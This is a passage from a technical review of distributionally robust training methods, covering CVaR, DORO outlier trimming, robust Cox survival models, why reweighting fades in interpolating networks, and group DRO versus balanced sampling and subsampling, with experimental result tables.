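On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues formed 16 overlapping groups by combining hair colour with features such as sex, age and hair style. Compared with ERM, CVaR at α = 0.1 raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. CVaR was also less stable than ERM. From one pass through the data to the next, its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.5 points, compared with 8.6. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to decide which pass to keep, so the reported accuracies depended on some group labels.

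The CVaR guarantee does little to explain the gain on CelebA. Blond men, the smallest group, account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. Bounding their average loss directly by the CVaR would require α = 0.0085, but the best results came from values between 0.1 and 0.25. At α = 0.2, blond men can make up at most 4% of the highest-loss images that CVaR averages over, and the guarantee only limits their average loss to about 23 times the CVaR. The larger α probably worked better because it spread the weight over more images, which reduced the influence of wrong labels and chance.

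### Dropping the largest losses before stressing the rest

The proposed remedy, DORO, assumes that the very largest losses are mostly outliers and that the next largest come from groups on which the model performs poorly. At each training step, the algorithm sets aside the fraction ε of the minibatch with the largest losses and finds the threshold η for the CVaR or chi-squared worst-case loss over the rest. It then holds η fixed and updates the model to reduce that loss. Examples are set aside for one step only, so an example can count again if the model later fits it better. The developer chooses ε, which should be at least the true fraction of outliers.

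The table lists average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it. Zhai and colleagues took the toxic comments from the dataset that Koh and colleagues used, but trained their own models.

| Training objective | COMPAS | CelebA | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
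| Chi-squared DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, DORO with CVaR was 18 points more accurate than ERM on the worst group and only two points less accurate on average. The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On COMPAS the gains over ERM are below half a point, and on toxic comments the confidence intervals for the worst group overlap. DORO also reduced the fluctuations in worst-group accuracy between passes but did not remove them. On CelebA with CVaR at α = 0.1, the standard deviation was still 16.8 points.

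The CelebA rows for CVaR use different values of α, 0.1 without DORO and 0.2 with it. At α = 0.2, plain CVaR scored 95.5% on average and 49.9% on the worst group, slightly below ERM. Adding DORO with ε = 0.005 raised the worst-group score to 72.2%. At that setting, DORO drops two of the roughly 80 images that CVaR emphasises in each minibatch of 400. If outliers explain the whole difference, including those two images at each step lowered worst-group accuracy by 22.3 points. Choosing which training pass to keep may also have contributed to the difference, because it favours any method whose worst-group accuracy is high at some point in training.

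### What the error bounds cover

Zhai and colleagues proved a bound on how much outliers can mislead DORO. Let σ be the root-mean-square loss on clean data. If the model minimises the DORO objective exactly and data are unlimited, its CVaR on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most

(2σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)).

With lighter tails, the error shrinks faster as ε falls, and for bounded losses it is proportional to ε. Chi-squared DRO is more sensitive. Its bound requires more than a finite second moment, and with a finite fourth moment the error is of order ε^(1/4). The paper also proves that no method can improve on these powers of ε under the same assumptions.

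Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that this theory concerns the exact minimiser, not the algorithm above. The algorithm has no error bound or limit on computing time, so nobody knows whether it gets close to the minimiser.

Another of the bounds applies to groups directly. If the smallest group has share α, the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of two numbers: three times the DORO objective with CVaR, and

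(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)).

This bound is informative only when outliers are much rarer than the smallest group. Under any training method, a group with a share of at least α has a mean squared loss of at most σ²/α, so its average loss is at most σ/√α. The bound is smaller than that only if ε/(1 − ε) is below α/9, which on CelebA requires an ε under 0.1%. At ε = 0.5%, which worked best in the experiments, the bound is 25σ, while σ/√α is about 11σ. The theory therefore does not predict the success on CelebA.

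### Identical losses from a small group and from outliers

The proof that the error bound can't be improved also shows whether loss values alone can separate a small group from outliers. Suppose a developer must choose between two models. Model A has a loss of 0 on 99% of the records and 10 on the other 1%. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on every record.

| What the 1% is | CVaR of A, α = 0.1 | CVaR of B, α = 0.1 | Better model |
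|---|---|---|---|
| A real group | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Outliers | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The data are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the data must choose the same model in both. It will be wrong by 0.5 in one of them, and more records of the same kind won't help. The choice matters more for the group itself, whose loss is 10 under model A and 0.5 under model B.

DORO with ε = 0.01 always chooses model A here because it drops the 1% before comparing the models. A group whose share is at most ε can drop out of the objective entirely, however high its loss. A slightly larger group is only partly protected. If its share is 2% and ε is 1%, half of its members can have any loss without affecting the objective.

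On CelebA, ε = 0.01 corresponds to 1,627 images, more than the 1,387 images of blond men. Even ε = 0.005 corresponds to 814 images, enough to remove 59% of the blond men. In experiments at α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased to 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5% of the dataset consists of outliers. The same curve could arise if larger values of ε began to remove blond men. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, but a person could check the 814 images to find out.

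Zhai and colleagues described their results as a positive answer to the question that Hashimoto and colleagues left open. That description holds when outliers are rarer than every group that matters and have larger losses, but their own example with two models shows that it can't hold in general.

### Survival models with trimming

In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (October 2026), Kim, Jo and Chae extend DORO to medical survival models, which predict how long patients will live. They work mainly with the Cox model, which gives each patient a risk score. Its loss compares a patient who dies with all the patients still under observation at that time. Each patient's contribution to the loss depends on other patients, so a program can't simply sort separate losses and drop the largest.

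The method keeps two weights for every patient. The first is at most 1/((1 − ε)n), so a fraction ε of the patients can have zero weight. The second is at most 1/α times the first. The method repeatedly raises the second weights where this increases the total loss, lowers the first weights where their caps on the second weights prevent the largest increases, and then updates the model using the second weights. For losses that do separate into one term per example, this objective matches DORO's with CVaR.

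The method was tested on 3,000 simulated patients, of whom 90% belonged to a main group, 8% to a minority and 2% were outliers. A higher value of the first feature raised the risk in both groups. A higher value of the second raised it in the main group but lowered it in the minority. Among the outliers, both features lowered the risk, and did so twice as strongly. In the test data, 20% of patients belonged to the minority and none were outliers.

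The C-index is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by risk, where 0.5 is chance. An ordinary Cox model had a C-index of about 0.55 on the worse-served group. Chi-squared DRO fluctuated widely during training, as did the new method at α = 0.1 without trimming. With ε = 0.05, the new method was stable and scored close to 0.70.

The simulation suits the method because the chosen ε of 0.05 lies between the share of outliers (2%) and the share of minority patients (8%), and because the outliers contradict the main pattern more strongly than the minority does. If the minority had made up only 3% of the patients, the method could have discarded all of it at the same ε.

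The researchers used real patient data from METABRIC, a set of breast cancer records, and FLC, a dataset from a study of blood proteins and survival in the general population. They added outliers by taking the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk and giving them new survival times typical of low-risk patients. They used no group labels in training or validation. The table gives the C-index for linear models, with settings chosen by the average loss on the worst 10% of validation data.

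| Method | METABRIC, all | METABRIC, worst group | FLC, all | FLC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox model | 0.618 | 0.501 | 0.793 | 0.618 |
| Cox model that discounts outliers | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.793 | 0.611 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.797 | 0.626 |
| Trimming plus worst case | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.798 | 0.631 |

On METABRIC, the combined method did better than either remedy alone. The differences on FLC are too small to be strong evidence, since the worst group's score had a standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. Better ranking also came with less accurate survival probabilities. On FLC, the integrated Brier score, which measures error in those probabilities, was 0.119 for the combined method and 0.100 for the ordinary Cox model. On METABRIC, the figures were 0.184 and 0.176.

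### Information that can separate the two

Averaging losses over people who share recorded characteristics is one way to resolve the ambiguity. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) does this to evaluate finished models. A user chooses variables such as age or whether a blood test was ordered. The method estimates the expected loss for each combination of their values, then finds the fraction of the data with the highest expected losses.

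Suppose a model misdiagnoses 40 of 100 patients in one clinic and 90 of 900 elsewhere. Each error has a loss of 1, so CVaR at α = 0.1, the average loss over the worst tenth of the records, is also 1, and those records can come from any clinic. Averaging by clinic first gives expected losses of 0.4 and 0.1, so the worst tenth of the data is now the first clinic, with a loss of 0.4. Random label errors spread evenly over the clinics would raise both averages by similar amounts and would rarely change which is higher. Tilting each annotator's average loss, which worked well against random labels, relies on the same averaging.

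The user can also hold some variables fixed. For example, the method can search for the worst change in how doctors order tests while keeping the patients' ages and histories the same. This rules out worst cases with an implausible patient population. However, the recorded variables must be related to the neglected group. If one clinic's labels are systematically wrong, its average loss will also be high, and the method can't distinguish bad labels from bad predictions.

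Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas instead assume that the clean features have limited variance in every direction. Outliers that move an average far from its true value must then create unusual variance in some direction, which an algorithm can detect without using the loss. For linear models with losses such as absolute error or logistic loss, their method's error is of order √ε even when an adversary picks the outliers, and it does not grow with the number of features.

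They guard against a different kind of shift, though. Their uncertainty set, based on Wasserstein distance, contains the distributions produced by moving the inputs a limited average distance. For these models the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters, so no group gets extra weight. Huang, Lei and Shi (2026), in *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also separate the two tasks. Their method first reduces the influence of suspicious examples, then protects against changes to inputs, such as image rotation. They report better results than several earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with mixed corruptions. They warn that existing methods may mistake unusual but valid examples for outliers, and small groups pose the same difficulty.

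Some methods reconstruct the missing groups instead. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation*, several use a limited validation set to find hidden groups and then apply group DRO, while another compares the training data with a carefully selected reference dataset to find misleading features. Methods that treat high-loss examples as the minority lack this extra information, so they can mistake outliers for minority examples. Outliers and shifts between groups are easier to handle together when the data is already sorted by group. Cao, Li and colleagues study that case for a single-neuron model in *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron*, allowing both arbitrary label noise and shifts between the groups.

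## Why worst-case training can return the ordinary classifier

Even on clean data, worst-case training can return the same classifier as ERM, for two separate reasons. Developers judge classifiers by their error rate, which counts every mistake equally, so the worst-case version of that rate has no particular mistakes to emphasize. A large network can also fit every training example, which leaves no losses to reweight.

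### Worst-case error rises with ordinary error

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied DRO with a divergence ball and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They proved that, of two models, the one with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless its worst-case rate is already 100%, in which case the other model's is too.

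The proof uses the fact that the loss has only two values. The worst-case weighting moves weight from correct answers to mistakes. All mistakes have the same loss, so they can all get the same weight without lowering the weighted total. The number of mistakes is then the only property of the model that affects the worst-case loss.

For CVaR, worst-case error is simply the ordinary error divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%, as *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves. At α = 0.2, errors of 5% and 8% become 25% and 40%. The other balls give different numbers in the same order:

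| Ordinary error | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Chi-squared ball, radius 0.5 | KL ball, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 27% | 38% |
| 8% | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| 25% | 100% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 100% | 89% | 88% |

This can harm small groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people form a minority. Model A is wrong about all 50 and right about everyone else, while model B makes 60 mistakes, only 3 of them in the minority. CVaR at α = 0.2 is 25% for A and 30% for B, so choosing the model with the lower CVaR means choosing the one that is wrong about the whole minority. Likewise, a developer who uses worst-case error on validation data to choose a setting, such as the amount of regularisation, will choose the one with the lowest ordinary error.

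Choosing at random between several classifiers partly avoids this problem. If five classifiers are each wrong about a different 5% of the examples, and one is picked at random for each prediction, the average error is still 5%, but the mistakes are spread over 25% of the examples, each with an expected loss of 0.2. CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from 25% for a single classifier to 20%.

### Training on a smoother loss

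Developers can't train on the error rate because it has no useful gradient. They instead use a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which assigns some mistakes a larger loss than others. The ranking result doesn't apply to surrogate losses, but Hu and colleagues have two further theorems that do.

One result assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The loss must also be calibrated, as cross-entropy and the logistic loss are, which means that ERM with this loss would predict the most probable label for every input. Under these assumptions, DRO also predicts the label most probable in the training distribution. Suppose that for some input, label A is right 70% of the time and label B 30%. If the model predicted B, the cases labelled A would have the larger losses, and the worst-case weighting would make A even more common. Predicting A would then be better, so predicting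 B cannot be the solution.

The other theorem covers limited models with a single output and finite data. Wherever DRO training converges, ERM with a steeper loss could converge too. The steeper loss multiplies the original slope by a factor that is larger for examples with larger losses. For example, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Multiplying its slope by the tilting factor exp(tℓ) at t = 1 gives exactly the slope of the exponential loss, exp(−m). At a margin of −5, this raises the size of the slope from 0.99 to 148. An easy picture with a wrong label can have a margin like that, so the steeper loss is much more sensitive to outliers.

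Under this theorem, DRO and ordinary training can still give different classifiers. For example, a linear model can draw different boundaries under the logistic and exponential losses. But both are ordinary losses for fitting the training distribution, which weakens the case for expecting DRO to improve on ordinary training. Lowering the worst-case surrogate loss need not lower the worst-case error rate.

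Regression is different because developers usually train and test with the same loss, and that loss takes many values. In the earlier problem with 90 people at 0 and 10 people at 10, the answer 1 has a lower loss than the answer 5 under ERM, but a higher loss under CVaR at α = 0.1 (81 versus 25). Hu and colleagues accept that DRO can make regression more robust to shifts, but warn that DRO can also be extremely sensitive to outliers.

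### Narrower uncertainty sets

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the uncertainty set, which lets the worst-case distribution reweight every example separately. They propose giving all examples in a group the same weight and limiting how far the group weights can move. The developer chooses the groups, such as classes, known subtypes or data sources.

Reweighting whole groups instead of single examples reverses the ranking of models A and B. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5 and separate weights for each example, the worst-case error is 27% for A and 30% for B. If all examples in a group must be reweighted by the same factor, A stays at 27% but B drops to 6%, because its error rate is 6% in both the minority and the majority. The earlier formula for a chi-squared ball still applies if the ball is small enough to leave every group some weight, with the variance of the error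 rates between groups in place of the variance of the losses.

They tested this on eight datasets using linear models, regularised cross-entropy, and a KL radius of 0.5. The table shows five representative datasets, where "worst mix" is the error rate under the least favourable class proportions within that radius.

| Dataset | ERM | DRO | Grouped DRO | ERM, worst mix | DRO, worst mix | Grouped DRO, worst mix |
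|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

They also ran four tests in which the proportions of subtypes changed instead. Ordinary DRO had a higher average error than ERM in all twelve tests, though sometimes by very little. By the ranking theorem, a higher error rate also means a higher worst-case error rate over the full ball. So DRO returned a somewhat worse classifier than ERM here, rather than exactly the same one, and the researchers suspect outliers are the cause. When they scored the models by cross-entropy instead, DRO did have the lowest worst-case loss, so the optimisation had worked.

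Grouped DRO beat ERM on the worst mix in eleven of the twelve tests, but its training objective was close to this test measure and used the same radius. It usually reduced accuracy on the original mix, by as much as 17 points for subtypes of letters. It also requires group labels.

### Importance weights fade during training

Narrower sets do not help once a model fits every training example perfectly. If every loss is zero, so is every weighted average of the losses, and the model is optimal for ERM, CVaR, divergence-ball DRO and group DRO. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues trace a version of this argument to 2014 work by Junfeng Wen, Chun-Nam Yu and Russell Greiner.

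A large network can usually fit the same data perfectly in many ways, and some of these fits may work better for a small group than others. Reweighting could still matter if it led training to a different one. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this for importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number, usually to correct for a difference between training and test proportions.

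They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained, and accuracy was between 80% and 85% at every weighting. On an average test picture, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same answer, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise, but the weights evidently affected the answers no more than the random starting point did.

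The effect of the weights also faded when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. Removing examples of one class did change the final predictions. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading in a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs for 500 passes over the data.

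The effect of the weights can take far longer to fade than ordinary training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune it for three or four passes over the training data, but under the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

### The reweighting theorem

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a theoretical explanation for fixed weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended it to weights that change during training, which includes many forms of DRO.

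A linear model with three parameters illustrates the proof. Suppose it must predict 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 for the input (0, 1, 1), with squared error as the loss. The gradient on each example is a multiple of its input, so training that starts from zero can only reach parameters of the form a × (1, 0, 1) + b × (0, 1, 1), however the examples are weighted. Only a = 2/3 and b = −1/3 fit both examples, which gives the parameters (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The parameters (1, 0, 0) also fit both, but training from zero cannot reach them under any weighting. Giving the second example 99% of the weight changes the path and speed of training, but it still ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3).

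The theorem has three main cases:

| Model | Loss | Reweighted training compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared | Same parameters |
| Very wide network | Squared | Nearly the same predictions |
| Linear | Logistic | Same decision boundary |

All three cases require a small learning rate, very long training, and linearly independent inputs (for networks, linearly independent gradients at the start). With squared loss, both methods must also start from the same parameters. For networks, the bound on the difference shrinks only as the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

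Each weight must also converge to a limit above zero. Tilted risk meets this condition if all the losses approach zero, because exp(tℓ) then approaches 1 and the weights become equal. Group DRO meets it if the losses shrink fast enough for their running totals to stay finite. CVaR may not, since it gives zero weight to every loss below its threshold. For linear models with squared loss, though, the training loss only has to reach zero, regardless of how the weights behave.

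With the logistic loss, no finite parameters reach zero loss, so training keeps enlarging them. The boundary approaches the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible. Wang and colleagues explain that weights don't affect this boundary because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't move the boundary. The effect of weighting fades as margins grow. For a large margin m, the loss is about exp(−m), so multiplying it by w is the same as reducing the margin by log w. Even a weight of 256 reduces the margin by only 5.5, which matters when margins are around 10 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000.

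Zhai and colleagues also proved that a weak L2 penalty doesn't help. For wide networks with squared loss, if the training loss still falls below a small number e, the penalised model's predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √e. They showed this with a linear model on six pictures of digits, five zeros and a one. With no penalty or a small one, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a penalty 100 times larger, the three solutions differed, but the models no longer fitted the data.

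The theorem concerns the end of training, but practical methods often stop earlier. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that these methods still do not significantly improve on ERM in real applications. That claim is too general, because group DRO had a large gain over ERM on toxic comments in the tests by Koh and colleagues.

### Early stopping and losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the weights' influence fades because the usual losses have an exponential tail, not because the network is large. They propose a loss that falls like 1/m, or another negative power of the margin m, once m is large. With a 1/m loss, multiplying every large margin by ten divides every loss by ten. The ratios between losses stay the same, so the weights keep their influence however long training runs.

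Suppose there are two examples, whose inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the parameter vector also has length 1 and the inputs span the space, the margins satisfy m₁² + m₂² = 1. Minimising 1/m₁ + w/m₂ under this condition gives

m₂/m₁ = w^(1/3).

With the logistic loss, the ratio would approach 1 for any w. The cube root also explains why the paper recommends a weight of 1,000, rather than the usual 10, for a class with a tenth as many examples. Each of those examples needs about ten times the margin for the class to influence the boundary as much as the larger class, and ten is the cube root of 1,000.

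For a linear model with far more dimensions than examples, they proved that weights near this cube let the error approach zero as the problem grows, provided the two classes are far enough apart. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. These proofs assume that each class forms one cluster and that both classes are equally common in the test set.

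They then trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on a 2% sample of CelebA in which one group had 33 pictures. The test sets were balanced. "Raised weights" are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for the cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.

| Training | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, polynomial | Faces, cross-entropy | Faces, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
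| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Usual weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Raised weights | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Usual weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Raised weights, stopped early | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

As predicted, when the networks fitted all the training data, weights helped with the polynomial loss and not with cross-entropy. But early stopping helped at least as much. On the faces, it raised the result for weighted cross-entropy by 5.6 points, to above the best polynomial result without early stopping. On the animals, the polynomial loss with the usual weights only matched unweighted cross-entropy, and it did better only after the researchers raised the weights. To choose when to stop early, the researchers needed validation data weighted to match the test set.

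Other remedies change the model's scores instead of the weights, so that rare classes must reach larger margins. In theory, the effect of adding a constant to a score should fade as a weight's does, while the effect of multiplying the score should last. After careful tuning on the animals, the polynomial loss reached 67.3%, a loss with added constants 66.9%, and a loss with both changes 69.3%. The success of the added constants suggests that a network can fit all its training data and still be far from the limit that the theory describes.

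### Theory since 2025

Two later papers show that this result holds at the end of training but explains little of what happens before then. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a simplified network trained with squared loss, where half the classes have R times as many examples as the other half. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same fit. Before reaching it, ERM learns to tell the common classes apart, then the common classes from the rare ones, and finally the rare classes from each other.

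The last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first under ERM. If the weights are proportional to 1/√(class size), the slowest takes only √2 × √(R + 1)/(√R + 1) times as long as the fastest:

| Imbalance R | ERM | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as long | 1.13 times as long |
| 100 | 10 times as long | 1.29 times as long |

For any R, the reweighted figure stays below √2, or about 1.41. In an experiment on digits with R = 10, ERM separated the two common classes by step 40 but took 183 steps to start separating the rare ones. Reweighted training had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. The theory describes how models fit the training data, not how accurate they are on new data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis add that even linear models approach the max-margin classifier extremely slowly, so few practical models get close to it.

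Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common case in which interpolation often doesn't occur. Developers sometimes keep a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on new data. That layer is small enough that it often cannot fit every example, so weights continue to matter. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions and squared loss, they derived the weight that makes the two error rates equal. If the rare class has share p and the layer has k parameters per training example, the weight is

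r + (r − 1) × k/(2p − k), where r = (1 − p)/p.

With plenty of data, k is close to zero and the formula gives r, the usual ratio of class sizes. With less data, the weight must be larger. If p = 0.2, the weight is 4 when k is near zero, 7 at k = 0.2 and 13 at k = 0.3. At k = 0.4 or more, no weight can equalise the errors. Weighting can equalise the errors only if the number of rare examples is more than half the number of parameters.

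Tests on real images supported the formula's general trend more than its exact values. Stromberg and colleagues counted only the directions in which the network's features varied appreciably, and there were three for a task on hair in CelebA. With 20 training examples, the formula raises the weight from about 3.8 to 5.3, and the larger weight gave much better accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives nearly the usual ratio, but a different weight worked better in the experiment. Stromberg and colleagues suggest a small difference between the validation and test data as one explanation.

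## Shifts between groups when group labels are known

When every training example has a group label, a developer can compute each group's average loss instead of guessing which large losses come from a neglected group. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest average loss. It has produced large gains for small groups, but simpler methods that use the same labels often perform nearly as well.

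### The algorithm and its three test datasets

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced the usual training algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For each example drawn from a group, it multiplies the group's weight by exp(s × loss), where s is a small step size, so the weight rises gradually. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group afresh at every step, was unstable in some settings. The gradual algorithm's running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

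For convex losses, the algorithm's error bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Going from 4 groups to 64 therefore requires at least 256 times as many steps to keep the same bound.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets in which a shortcut predicts the label for most examples.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
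|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Sex | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "no" and "never" suggest contradiction | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with such a word |

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of each kind on a matching background. Some later papers swap the two kinds of bird when they list the group sizes.

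### Results with and without early stopping

Each cell below gives average test accuracy, then worst-group test accuracy. All the networks were pretrained on large general datasets. The image models that were stopped early were trained for one pass through the training data, and the text models for three.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
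| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

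On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group when trained to convergence, because both models fitted nearly every training example. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% for ERM and 88.3% for group DRO, but group DRO's average accuracy was 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

Regularisation narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, while the worst-case objective determined which group the model fitted when it could not fit them all. With the strong penalty on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.4% in training and 37.8% in testing for ERM, compared with 93.4% and 86.7% for group DRO.

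The 63-point lead with early stopping overstates the benefit of group DRO, because ERM did worse with early stopping than when trained to convergence. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM reached 47.8% and group DRO reached 88.9%.

Waterbirds is a partial exception to the interpolation theory. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy at convergence was 17 points higher than ERM's, although both models fitted the training data perfectly. The paper's description of the converged models as performing alike holds only for the other two datasets.

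Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test results. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct for this, an adjusted version of the method adds C/√(group size) to each group's loss before comparing groups. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so the small group's loss must be 0.23 lower for the two adjusted losses to be equal. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment was too large, and larger groups lost accuracy.

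### Balanced sampling gives much of the same gain

Balanced sampling draws every group equally often, so with four groups, each keeps 25% of the weight throughout training. Group DRO instead keeps moving weight towards whichever group still has a high loss.

If the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In one example by Sagawa and colleagues, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

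Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later repeated the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, as did Yang, Zhang and colleagues in *Change is Hard*. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy first for balanced sampling and then for group DRO.

| Dataset | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0 / 91.4 | 87.6 / 87.1 | 77.7 / 78.6 |
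| CelebA | 83.3 / 88.9 | 84.3 / 86.9 | 87.4 / 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 64.8 / 77.7 | 69.6 / 78.0 | 72.3 / 76.0 |
| Toxic comments | Not tested | 72.0 / 69.9 | 73.3 / 70.6 |

The worst-case objective has a clear advantage on MultiNLI in all three studies, and a smaller one on CelebA. Results on Waterbirds are mixed, and balanced sampling was slightly better in both comparisons on toxic comments. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is mild. The negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so making all six groups the same size greatly distorts the data to correct a small problem. Group DRO, by contrast, can stop emphasizing a group once its loss has fallen.

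Group DRO's lead over ERM depends heavily on how researchers tuned ERM. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 47.8% for Sagawa and colleagues, 62.6% for Yang and colleagues, and 79.7% for Idrissi and colleagues. Group DRO scored between 86.9% and 89.0% in all three studies, so its lead was 41, 26 and 7 points respectively. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. In their study, balanced sampling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about five points, and group DRO scored less than three points above that.

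An even simpler method, subsampling, discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 on CelebA, about 3% of the original CelebA set, yet worst-group accuracy was still 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. Averaged over the four datasets, subsampling scored 78.8% and group DRO 80.5%. Without MultiNLI, subsampling was ahead, at 82.2% against 81.3%. Subsampling was also about seven times as fast as group DRO, and it lost only 1.5 points without early stopping or a strong penalty, compared with 10.3 for group DRO.

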